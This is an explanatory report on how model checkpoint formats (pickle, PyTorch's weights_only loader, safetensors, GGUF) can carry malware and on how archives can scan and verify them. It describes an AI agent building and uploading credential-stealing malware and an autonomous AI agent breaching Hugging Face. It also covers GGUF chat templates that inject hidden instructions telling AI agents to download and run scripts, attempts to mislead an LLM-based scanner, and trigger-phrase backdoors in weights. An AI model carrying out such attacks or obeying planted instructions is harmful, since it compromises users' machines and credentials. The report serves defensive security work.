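Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, an article last updated in July 2026, describes a clearer attempt to install malware. The security company found four `.pth` files from a single Hugging Face account. Of the three whose sizes Rapid7 gives, two were 495 bytes and one was 1,583 bytes, far too small for any useful model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files.

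When someone loaded one of the 495-byte files, it downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. The script then fetched a Linux program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The largest of the three `.pth` files fetched this program from the same Hugging Face account. Rapid7 identified the program as VShell, a tool that professional security testers use and that criminals and suspected state-backed groups have adopted. Rapid7 did not say who uploaded the files or name any victims.

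If an archived pickle file downloads its main program, its effect depends on what is at the internet address when someone loads it, even if the file itself has not changed in thirty years. By then, the address may be dead or belong to somebody else. Loading the file on a machine with no network connection would stop the download.

The most recent pickle case is a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which JFrog reported on November 24, 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out cyberattacks, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

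The repository contained two malicious pickle files, one in PyTorch's legacy format. It also contained Python scripts with the same payload, which would run if a user allowed the loading software to execute code from the repository. The payload collected passwords and access keys from the computer it ran on and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent tested it on its own machine and leaked its own OpenAI key and database password.

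Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model with no weights, so Hugging Face's pickle scanner had nothing to flag. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The only stolen data JFrog found came from the agent itself. PyTorch's restricted loading mode would have blocked the two pickle files but not the scripts.

### Malware outside the weights

Attackers do not need to put anything in the weights file if they can persuade users to run another file from the repository. The security company HiddenLayer found such a case on May 7, 2026, and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository copied the description of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run an extra file, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux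 or a Mac.

The script printed fake training results to look genuine while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. Hosting the command there let the attackers change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, and took screenshots. On other systems, the attack failed silently.

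The `privacy-filter` repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with nearly the same script.

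Datasets can carry malware in a similar way. Besides the 91 models, Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent details of the user's computer to a remote server.

The Russian news story *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a large group of fake copies of the Qwen2 language model on Hugging Face. The fakes used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

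A month later, researchers found malware in GGUF files, a data-based format that many people use to run language models on their own computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The title refers to "victims", but Düzgün notes that downloads are not a count of people.

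The account `Mir2k` uploaded two of the five files. Each had a Windows remote-control program added after the last tensor, where the loading software never reads. The program could not start by itself. On November 26, the uploader changed the chat template, a short piece of code in the file that prepares each conversation for the model. The new template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the hidden program.

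The other three models came from an account called `timdedid`. If a user's message contained "What is", the template added an instruction, hidden from the user, that told any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) counts 482 downloads for these three models and 1,946 for the two from `Mir2k`.

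*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that `Mir2k` uploaded its models on November 22 and 24 and that Hugging Face later disabled all five. Anyone who downloaded a `Mir2k` model before November 26 has the hidden program without the template that activates it. A copy archived in those first days would behave like a normal model but contain Windows malware.

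### What hub cases can tell an archive

All these attackers needed only an account to publish their files. It is harder to get a malicious file into an archive that accepts checkpoints only from known laboratories, because an attacker would have to break into or deceive the laboratory or the archive. The rate of malicious files on Hugging Face therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate in such an archive. None of the cases above involved a stored archive or a laboratory's own copies of its checkpoints.

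The cases also provide little evidence about tampering with models themselves. Nearly all the payloads attacked the user's computer, and none of those described in the reports edited a model's weights as Sleepy Pickle does. This may partly reflect what the researchers were looking for. Casey and colleagues, for instance, defined a malicious model as one that performs dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running commands, and swapping two tensors in `data.pkl` involves neither.

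A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to the danger an archive faces. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that some of the stolen credentials were for cloud services. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

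Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls these findings "bounded" because they cover only what investigators examined. It adds that the absence of an unauthorised software release does not prove that the intruder could not have made one. An archive that had recorded its own hashes of public models before July could check for tampering by downloading those models again and comparing the hashes, without relying on the hub's logs.

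An attacker can also publish files under a trusted name without breaking into the hub. Zhao and colleagues note that someone with a leaked access token, a kind of password for software, could replace files in a respected organisation's account. They cite a 2023 report of more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens. An attacker could also register a model name that a respected organisation has abandoned. An archive that looks up an old model by name might then accept the attacker's file unless it checks the file against the laboratory's published hash.

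## Can scanners and restricted loaders make an old checkpoint safe to open?

When a laboratory has not published a hash of its checkpoint, an archivist can use two kinds of tool. A scanner inspects the file without loading it, and a restricted loader opens the file but lets it call only functions on an approved list. Both stop most known attacks, but neither guarantees that a file is safe. A result from either can also go out of date as people discover new flaws.

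### How scanners judge a file

A pickle file has to import a function, normally by name, before calling it. A scanner reads the file's opcodes without executing them and collects these names. Hugging Face runs this kind of scan on every pickle file that users upload, displays the names next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. The site also checks uploads with ClamAV, a general antivirus program that does not cover pickle attacks.

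The scanner then compares the names with a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of functions that its developers consider dangerous. Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist of functions considered safe and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

A denylist lets through any dangerous function that its developers did not think of. An allowlist flags every harmless function that its developers left out, and models use many functions from machine-learning libraries. Fickling's default list permits only a few of Python's basic types, such as `set` and `bool`. In tests by Qin and colleagues, it flagged 99.5% of benign models, so an alarm from Fickling on its default settings is almost useless to an archivist.

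Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, does not actively audit Python packages, and warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof". Studies from 2025 and 2026, including *PickleBall* and one by Qin and colleagues, found many malicious files that scanners miss.

### Why the same function can be harmless or harmful

Some functions are almost always a bad sign. Python's `eval` runs text as code, and a benign checkpoint has little reason to use it. Others are ambiguous. A call to `getattr`, for example, can be safe or dangerous depending on which part of which object it retrieves and what the file does with the result.

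Qin and colleagues give examples of benign models that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged:

- A YOLO11 image model uses `getattr` to find `forward`, the method that runs its object-detection part.
- A model called `CUNI_FT-CROSS-LoRA` uses `getattr` to look up fixed training settings.
- A model from the weather centre ECMWF uses `functools.partial`, which fills in some of a function's arguments in advance, to set up its layers.

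The team ran PickleScan on 706 benign models from Hugging Face, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them, or one in four. The 706 consisted of 685 files without a valid scan result and 21 labelled "unsafe", so they are not a random sample of the site.

PickleScan's warning identifies the suspicious function but not how the file uses it. To clear a file, someone has to read its instructions and understand the library behind it. *PickleBall* describes such a review of `ner-english-fast`, a popular model that finds names in English text, after Hugging Face's scanner had marked some of its imports as suspicious. The reviewers checked the model's operations by hand, then read the source code of its library, flair, to confirm that each operation belonged there. They found the model benign, but the paper notes that few users could do this for every model.

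### A scanner that looks at context

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner published in October 2026, to automate this kind of review. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO starts the normal loading function, such as `torch.load`, and lets it find the pickle instructions inside the file. It takes over before any of them run.
2. It works through the instructions as the pickle machine would. When one would import, call or alter something outside an approved list, DITTO writes down what would have happened instead of doing it.
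3. It discards every step that has no connection to an unapproved function. For one malicious file that used `eval`, this cut 258 steps to two.
4. A language model reads what is left and judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

The team tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates in the table cover only the files it managed to scan.

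| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Benign files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO (average of three runs) | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. Both must be high for a scanner to score well. DITTO found all 92 malicious files and raised about seven false alarms per run, so its recall was 100% and its precision was about 93%. PickleScan also flagged every malicious file that it scanned, but most of its alarms were false.

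ModelScan gave no verdict on 218 files. An archive should record "no verdict" separately from "clean", because a script that only checks for warnings would treat the two results alike.

DITTO's perfect recall is uncertain because its test included only 92 malicious files. A scanner that misses 3% of malicious files would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. The same researchers also built the scanner and assembled the test. Because 336 of the test's files came from *PickleBall*'s collection, the two studies are not independent.

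The results also depend on the language model DITTO uses. The default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, an open model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The default model was inconsistent and raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of these, its reasoning described normal model loading before it concluded that the file was probably malicious.

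An attacker could also try to mislead the language model with text inside the file. DITTO caught such an attack in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. The approved list in the second step comes from the installed version of PyTorch, so updating PyTorch can change what the language model is given. An archive would need the same versions of the scanner, PyTorch and the language model to repeat a DITTO scan exactly in ten years.

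### How many alarms would be real?

About one file in eleven in DITTO's test was malicious. Real collections contain far fewer malicious files, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose that one checkpoint in 10,000 is malicious, and that an archive scans 10,000 of them with a tool that catches every malicious file and wrongly flags 0.7% of benign ones. The tool flags the one malicious file. It also flags 0.7% of the other 9,999, which is about 70. The archive has 71 alarms, and only one is real. The probability that a flagged file is malicious is therefore

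1 ÷ (1 + 0.007 × 9,999) ≈ 1.4%.

With the same error rates, 93% of the alarms in DITTO's test were real. At the false-alarm rates in the table, ModelScan would produce about 490 false alarms in this archive and PickleScan about 2,870.

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an example. Zhao and colleagues found that one in 4,800 pickle-based models on Hugging Face was malicious. At that rate, DITTO would raise about 34 false alarms for each real one. If an archive takes files only from known laboratories and malicious ones are as rare as one in 100,000, DITTO would raise about 700 false alarms for each real one.

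DITTO would need about 12 hours to scan 10,000 files at its average speed. A reviewer could then work through 70 reports in a reasonable time, especially since each one describes what the suspicious functions were doing. Reviewing 2,870 files would take much longer, and staff who see almost nothing but false alarms may stop reading them closely. False alarms often come in groups, so a reviewer who understands one YOLO model, for instance, can clear others faster. The reviewer still has to check how each file uses `getattr`, because an attacker could hide a malicious file among them.

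By the same arithmetic, if ModelScan misses 8.4% of malicious files and one file in 10,000 is malicious, only about one in 113,000 of the files it passes is malicious. This estimate assumes that the malicious files resemble those in the test. Anyone can download these scanners, so a patient attacker who is targeting an archive can keep changing a file until the scanners pass it, which makes a clean scan weaker evidence against that attacker than against a careless one.

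### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader calls only what is on its approved list, so it doesn't need to work out what a file would do. PyTorch's restricted loader is the `weights_only` setting of `torch.load`, available since version 1.13 (2022) and on by default since version 2.6.

PyTorch replaced Python's pickle machine with its own for this mode. When PyTorch's machine reaches an import opcode, it looks the name up in an approved list instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name is missing. According to comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list includes the functions that rebuild tensors, PyTorch's class for model parameters, and two of Python's standard dictionary types. These cover nearly everything an ordinary state dict needs.

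When PyTorch's developers announced the new default, they cited an attack inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. They wrote that an intern had disrupted the training of large models by, among other things, putting malicious code into checkpoints. These checkpoints belonged to the laboratory itself, unlike the files on Hugging Face. An archive that accepts files only from laboratories it trusts could still receive one that an insider had altered.

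Archivists can easily lose this protection without noticing. Some libraries, such as flair, turn off `weights_only` when they load their own models because the restricted loader would refuse them. Such a library then loads the archivist's file with ordinary pickle, even in a recent version of PyTorch. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` forces every call to `torch.load` to use the restricted mode.

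When the loader rejects a file, the error message gives the user two options: approve the blocked function, or turn off the restriction, which according to the message can lead to arbitrary code execution. PyTorch also provides `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which lists the unapproved functions and classes in a file without running it. The list can be incomplete because a file may create some types, such as number types from the numerical library NumPy, only as it loads.

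An archivist can approve a function for a single load with `safe_globals`, or for all later loads in the same session with `add_safe_globals`. Using `safe_globals` is safer, because a function that is harmless in one file may be dangerous in the next. Approving `getattr` for the whole session to load a YOLO model, for example, would remove much of the protection when opening other files.

The restricted loader should stop a payload like the one in Trail of Bits' Sleepy Pickle demonstration, because the payload needs functions outside the approved list. It does not stop someone from swapping two tensors in `data.pkl`, because that edit needs only approved functions. *PickleBall* likewise excludes changes to the weights from its threat model.

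### Flaws in the restricted loader

Researchers have twice found ways for a malicious file to get past `weights_only`. Both flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even when loaded in restricted mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. In the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the person who reported the flaw noted that PyTorch's documentation treated this mode as safe, so users relied on it for protection against malicious files. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

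The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had also relied on `weights_only`, turning it on to address a flaw of their own. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* explains that this did not solve the problem for anyone with an older PyTorch.

After that repair, PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6 called the restricted mode "secure to our knowledge", while noting that it had a much larger attack surface than safetensors. Version 2.6 already contained the second flaw, which became public in January 2026.

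OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) credits Ji'an Zhou with finding the flaw and rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The loader did not properly check some of a file's instructions and storage details, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the flaw affects versions before 2.10.0.

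| PyTorch version | `weights_only` on by default | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | No | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | Yes | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 2.10.0 and later | Yes | Fixed | Fixed |

An archivist can easily end up with a vulnerable version. The Linux distribution Debian still supplies PyTorch 2.6.0 in its trixie release and 1.13.1 in the older bookworm, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists both as vulnerable. Debian's security team considers the flaw minor and has issued no security advisory for either. This may be reasonable for most Debian users, who never open a stranger's checkpoint, but an archive may open thousands.

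The manual for PyTorch 2.6 described the approved list without mentioning any remaining danger. The current manual warns that `weights_only` does not prevent denial of service, where a file makes the program hang or crash, and that memory corruption may still be possible. It adds that a file can load correctly but produce an unexpected object that corrupts memory when other code uses it.

A third flaw, from March 2026, concerns `torch.export.load`. This function opens `.pt2` files, which newer versions of PyTorch can use to store a model's operations and weights together. VulDB's *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (2026) warns that the function can fall back to unrestricted pickle and that users had no setting to prevent this. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) rates the severity at only 1.9 because an attacker needs local access. It names version 2.10.0, the same release that fixed the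 previous flaw. As of its last update, in July 2026, the OSV entry said PyTorch's developers had not responded. Archives should therefore not assume that the default protection of `torch.load` extends to PyTorch's other loading functions.

### Checkpoints that the restricted loader refuses

Many benign checkpoints need functions that PyTorch has not approved. *PickleBall* took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle, succeeded in analysing 1,426, and compared the functions that each file used with PyTorch's approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that was not on the list. Users had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a single month. Only 36 different functions and classes were missing from the list, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

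Restricted loaders may refuse more files in an archive of older or more experimental models. Any file that contains a whole model object, rather than a state dict, will normally fail to load. PyTorch's manual recommends turning `weights_only` off for old checkpoints that hold a whole model, but its security policy says that users must never do this with an untrusted file. Both rules apply to an old research model saved this way if nobody can confirm its history. For untrusted models in general, the policy advises using an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, but a payload could still alter the model inside that environment.

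### A custom list for each library

*PickleBall* describes a loader designed to reduce these refusals. It is based on the idea that a model made with a particular library should need only the functions that the library uses to rebuild its own objects. The tool, also called PickleBall, reads the library's source code, starting from the model's class, to identify the types of object that such a model can contain and the functions needed to restore them. It then produces a list of names that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. For the YOLOv11 library, the first list had 1,816 entries and the second had 61.

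When a file imports something outside the list of allowed imports, PickleBall puts an empty placeholder in the model and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Many unexpected imports are leftovers from training, such as details of the optimiser, that a model does not need to run. A model loaded this way may therefore be missing parts of its training record.

The researchers tested their tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 files from collections of malicious models. They counted a benign model as a success only if it gave the same output as when loaded with ordinary pickle.

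| Loader | Benign models opened, of 252 | Malicious files blocked, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |

One of the 84 files was the mislabelled one that later researchers found harmless, so the loaders blocked at most 83 real attacks. Both loaders blocked more of the 84 files than the scanners in the same test detected. ModelScan missed 9, and Casey and colleagues' ModelTracer missed 40.

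PyTorch's `weights_only` loader opened every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from flair, PyAnnote (a speech-processing library), YOLOv5 or YOLOv11. An archivist who knows which library made a checkpoint can therefore often predict whether `weights_only` will open it. PickleBall opened 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of the 14 PyAnnote models, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. It also failed to open two speech models that PyTorch's loader could open.

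The 62.3% in this test is lower than the repository survey would suggest, partly because the researchers chose libraries that add their own classes to models. The survey better represents popular repositories in general.

PickleBall would be harder to use in an archive than on a current model, because it needs the source code for the right version of the library. One PyAnnote model failed because it relied on a class from an earlier version. The current library kept an empty version of the class for compatibility with old files, but PickleBall left it off the list because nothing else in the code used it. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their tool could analyse them. An archive that stores each library's source code alongside its models would at least have the code needed to make such a list.

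Even a perfect list of approved functions leaves some risk, since an attacker might combine them in a harmful way. *PickleBall* reports no known attack of this kind on its loader and leaves the question for future work.

### What to record, and when to check again

The history of `weights_only` shows how quickly a safety judgement can become outdated. An archivist who opened a suspicious file in PyTorch 2.5.1 with `weights_only` on was following the official advice of the time, but the file could still have run code. Version 2.6.0 fixed that flaw but still had another that nobody outside the project had reported yet. Hugging Face also updated its scanner after the nullifAI case, so a file that passed earlier might not pass now.

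An entry in the archive's records that reads only "scanned, clean" will therefore be of little use to a researcher in 2050. A useful entry would include:

- the file's hash and the date of the check
- the name and version of the scanner or loader, with its settings and any functions that staff approved by hand
- the result, with "no verdict" as a separate outcome
- the names of the functions that the file imports
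- for a scanner such as DITTO, the PyTorch version and the language model.

The list of imported functions is worth keeping because it describes the file, regardless of which functions are considered dangerous. If researchers later discover that a function is unsafe, the archive can search its records for that function to find which checkpoints to examine first. The original scanner may have missed some imports, so this search does not replace a new scan.

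Staff should repeat the check with current tools shortly before anyone opens a file, even if it arrived recently. A scan at intake is still useful because the depositor may be available to explain a suspicious function or supply a clean copy. Thirty years later, the archive will probably have better scanners, but the depositor will probably no longer be available to help.

Archives need a current loader for security, but a researcher may want the version of PyTorch that a model's makers used, to reproduce its original behaviour. For a model from 2023, that version has both `weights_only` flaws. An archive can keep the old version, but should use it only on an isolated machine and should not rely on its restricted mode to make an unknown file safe.

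## What does safetensors store, what does it rule out, and how widely is it used?

Safetensors is a data-only format that Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file holds tensors, a list that describes them and sometimes a few plain-text notes. Unlike a pickle file, it has no instructions for scanners and restricted loaders to judge, so an attacker cannot use it to make the loader call a function. The attacker can still change the numbers in the tensors, because the format includes nothing to verify that they match the ones a laboratory trained.

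### The format byte by byte

According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the format's documentation, a file has three parts in this order:

- 8 bytes that give the length of the header
- the header, a piece of JSON text with each tensor's name, number type, shape and position
- the tensors' numbers, as raw bytes.

Take a file with a single tensor, `w`, which holds the 32-bit floating-point numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in two rows of two. Its header is:

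```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This text has 57 characters. The reference library, which is the one Hugging Face wrote, adds seven spaces to make 64, so that the numbers start at a multiple of 8 bytes. The whole file is 88 bytes long:

| Position | Bytes (in hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long |
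| 8 to 64 | `7B 22 77 22` … `7D 7D` | The 57 characters of JSON |
| 65 to 71 | `20` seven times | Spaces |
| 72 to 87 | `00 00 80 3F`, `00 00 00 40`, `00 00 40 40`, `00 00 80 40` | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The two offsets are measured from the start of the numbers, so `w` begins at byte 0 of that part and ends just before byte 16. Safetensors always stores the numbers row by row, with the least significant byte of each number first. A PyTorch file instead records its byte order in a `byteorder` entry.

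The spaces are optional, so another program could leave them out and write a valid 81-byte file with the same tensor. Older versions of the reference library also put the tensors in a different order. Two safetensors files with different hashes can therefore hold identical tensors.

An archivist can read the header without loading the model. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* does this for GPT-2 over the internet, by requesting the first 8 bytes of the file and then only the header. One of the entries, `h.10.ln_1.weight`, has 768 numbers and the offsets 223154176 and 223157248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, or four for each number. For a file on disk, four lines of Python are enough:

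```
import json, struct
with open("model.safetensors", "rb") as f:
    length = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))[0]
    header = json.loads(f.read(length))
```

Both modules come with Python, and neither is specific to machine learning. If the safetensors library disappeared, a programmer with a one-page description of the format could write a new reader in an afternoon.

### Why the file cannot call a function

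When a pickle file contains the name `os.system`, the loader imports that function. A safetensors loader uses names only as labels, so it would load a tensor called `os.system` like any other tensor.

The other fields are also restricted. Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the core of the reference library, accepts 20 number types and rejects any other. Shapes and offsets must be whole numbers, and the optional notes stored under `__metadata__` must be text. A program could run that text as code, but this would be a flaw in that program, and the safetensors library doesn't do it.

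Before it returns any tensors, the library checks that:

- the header is no longer than 100 MB
- the first tensor starts at byte 0, and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ended
- each tensor's length fits its shape and number type (for `w`, 2 × 2 × 32 bits is 128 bits, or 16 bytes)
- the last tensor ends where the file ends.

Tensors therefore cannot overlap, and every byte after the header belongs to a named tensor. This rules out leftover data, such as the 994 numbers from a larger array that a PyTorch file can carry. The checks also limit the memory a malicious file can use, since the tensors together are never larger than the file.

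These limits apply only to the format. A bug in the loading software could still let a malformed file do damage, so Hugging Face and its partners paid for an outside review.

### The 2023 audit

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to examine the library, and two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one unrated. The unrated finding was that a script for converting pickle files loaded them without restriction.

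The library's core is in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and it used none of the "unsafe" features that switch some of that protection off. The consultants rated its memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic, input checking and documentation as weak.

One medium-severity finding was that the library ignored any data after the last tensor. Someone could append a second file, and the result would be valid in two formats. The consultants made such files by combining safetensors with PDF, ZIP, TFRecords (a TensorFlow data format) and the Keras model format. One program might then load the safetensors model while another loaded a Keras model with a backdoor from the same file. As a demonstration, the consultants made the audit report both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing the four sample files.

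Hugging Face fixed this within weeks by making the library reject any file with extra data at the end. An attacker can still make a file of this kind, although Hugging Face writes in the documentation that the ban on uncovered bytes prevents it. If the attacker lists the extra bytes in the header as one more tensor, the file would pass every check and still end in a complete ZIP archive, which ZIP software can find from the end of the file. The ban does force the attacker to declare the extra bytes, so an archivist who reads the list of tensors might notice them.

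Another finding, of low severity, matters more to an archive because the fix depends on other people's software. JSON's rules do not specify how a reader should handle a name that appears twice. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the reference library rejected such headers. Python's built-in JSON reader silently keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader keeps the first.

Suppose that someone writes this header for the earlier two-layer example, with the number types and shapes left out here for brevity:

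```
{"first":  {"data_offsets":[0,16]},
 "second": {"data_offsets":[16,32]},
 "first":  {"data_offsets":[16,32]},
 "second": {"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

A reader that keeps the first entries loads the original model, which turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 1). A reader that keeps the last entries swaps the two tensors and gets (2, 4). In both cases, the kept entries cover 32 bytes with no gap or overlap. Both readers load the same file, so the file hash is the same.

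Hugging Face responded by adding a ban on repeated names to the documentation, with the caveat that "not all parsers may respect this". The short Python program above would not enforce the ban. An archivist can refuse a header with a repeated name by using `object_pairs_hook`, an option in Python's JSON reader that passes every entry to a checking function.

The remaining medium-severity findings were a lack of tests with hostile input and a multiplication that could overflow. The library multiplies a tensor's dimensions to get its size. With large enough dimensions, the result could wrap around to a small number that matched the offsets, and the program would crash when it used the tensor. The library now checks each multiplication for overflow.

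A month after the audit, Trail of Bits reviewed the repairs and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Two of the nine led only to changes in the documentation. The conversion script gained a warning and a confirmation prompt. The remaining finding was that safetensors accepts empty tensors. Hugging Face had banned them, but reversed the ban after finding that PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

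EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* drew a confident conclusion from these results. This seems fair for the format, since the consultants found no way for a safetensors file to run code. The audit is getting old as evidence about today's library, because it covered one version of the code from March 2023. Developers have since added number types smaller than one byte, faster loading on Apple hardware and parallel saving. Trail of Bits also cautions that a review of fixed length cannot list every flaw.

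### Still no version number

Files in many formats begin with a signature (a few fixed bytes that identify the format) followed by a version number. Dahlgren and colleagues advised Hugging Face to add both to safetensors before more people adopted it, but the current specification includes neither.

An archivist can recognise a safetensors file without relying on its name by checking that the first 8 bytes give a plausible length and that the ninth is `7B`, the character `{`. The specification requires that character, but the reference library does not enforce it. According to a comment in the code, the check was to be added at version 0.4.0, but it is still switched off in code written after version 0.6.

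The lack of a version number has caused little trouble so far because the layout has hardly changed. The list of number types has grown, however. A reader from 2023 would reject a file that uses one of the newer 4-bit types, and the file would not include the library version needed to read it. A change to the layout would be worse, because readers would need some new way to tell old files from new ones. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* proposes such a change, moving the header to fix what it calls minor design flaws.

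An archive can make up for this with little effort by storing the specification and the library's source code with the model files, and recording which version of the library wrote each file.

The consultants also recommended replacing JSON with a purpose-built binary header, because different JSON parsers can interpret the same header differently, but Hugging Face kept JSON. This is useful for long-term storage because a person can open the file in any text viewer and read the tensors' names and shapes.

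### What the format does not protect

A safetensors file contains no checksum. In the 88-byte example, changing the byte at position 75 from `3F` to `BF` turns the first number from 1 into −1. The length stays the same, so the file passes every check. PyTorch's ZIP files at least have a CRC-32 checksum for each entry, but an archive that stores safetensors files must rely entirely on its own hashes.

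Small edits to the header can do as much harm. If someone changes `F32` to `I32`, the loader reads the same four bytes as a whole number, and 1 becomes 1,065,353,216. If someone swaps the offsets of two tensors with the same shape and number type, each tensor loads with the other's values, as happens after the two-character edit to `data.pkl`. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded before the edit would reveal either change.

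A hash does not help if the harm was in the weights from the start. The people who build a model, or anyone who trains it further, can train it to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. This backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so safetensors will preserve it, as it will preserve edited facts. If Trail of Bits had saved its edited GPT-2-XL as safetensors instead of hiding the edit in a pickle payload, the file would have been valid and its weights would have contained the claim about bleach.

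The file also leaves out most of what a researcher needs to run the model:

- the model's code, which says what to do with each tensor
- the configuration, which holds settings such as the number of layers
- for a language model, the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces and gives each piece a number.

These are separate files, so an attacker can change any of them without touching the weights. For instance, swapping two entries in the tokenizer's list would make the model receive one word in place of another. The code is the most dangerous of the three because it is often ordinary Python. Switching to safetensors would have removed the malicious pickle files from the fake `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` model, but not its malicious scripts.

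Developers usually split a large model into several safetensors files, with a small JSON index that lists which file holds each tensor. Neither the safetensors files nor the index has built-in protection against tampering, so an archive needs a hash for every file in the set, including the index.

### GGUF, ONNX and checkpoints from large training runs

Archives will also receive other formats. Qin and colleagues class GGUF and Protocol Buffers, the encoding that ONNX uses, as data-based formats alongside safetensors. Many checkpoints that laboratories write during training are still pickle files.

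| Format | What it holds | Does it use pickle? | What an archive should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Tensors and text notes | No | No version number; code and settings are in other files |
| GGUF | Tensors, settings, the tokenizer and often a chat template | No | Many copies have rounded weights; the chat template is code |
| ONNX | Tensors and the operations that use them | No | A single file cannot exceed 2 GB |
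| PyTorch distributed checkpoint | Pieces of tensors, often with the state needed to resume training | Yes, including its index | `weights_only` does not cover the index |
| Orbax, for Google's JAX library | Pieces of arrays, often with the state needed to resume training | No, for the arrays and their index | The files are only useful together |

GGUF appeared in August 2023, and *PickleBall* describes it as a format for loading and running models quickly. A GGUF file begins with an identifier (the letters GGUF) and a version number, both of which safetensors lacks. It also keeps the tokenizer and settings in the same file, which makes them harder to lose. But the chat template is code, and the attackers behind the `Mir2k` and `timdedid` models used it. People also often round the weights to fewer bits when making GGUF files, to save memory. A rounded copy cannot replace the original, because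 nobody can recover the lost digits.

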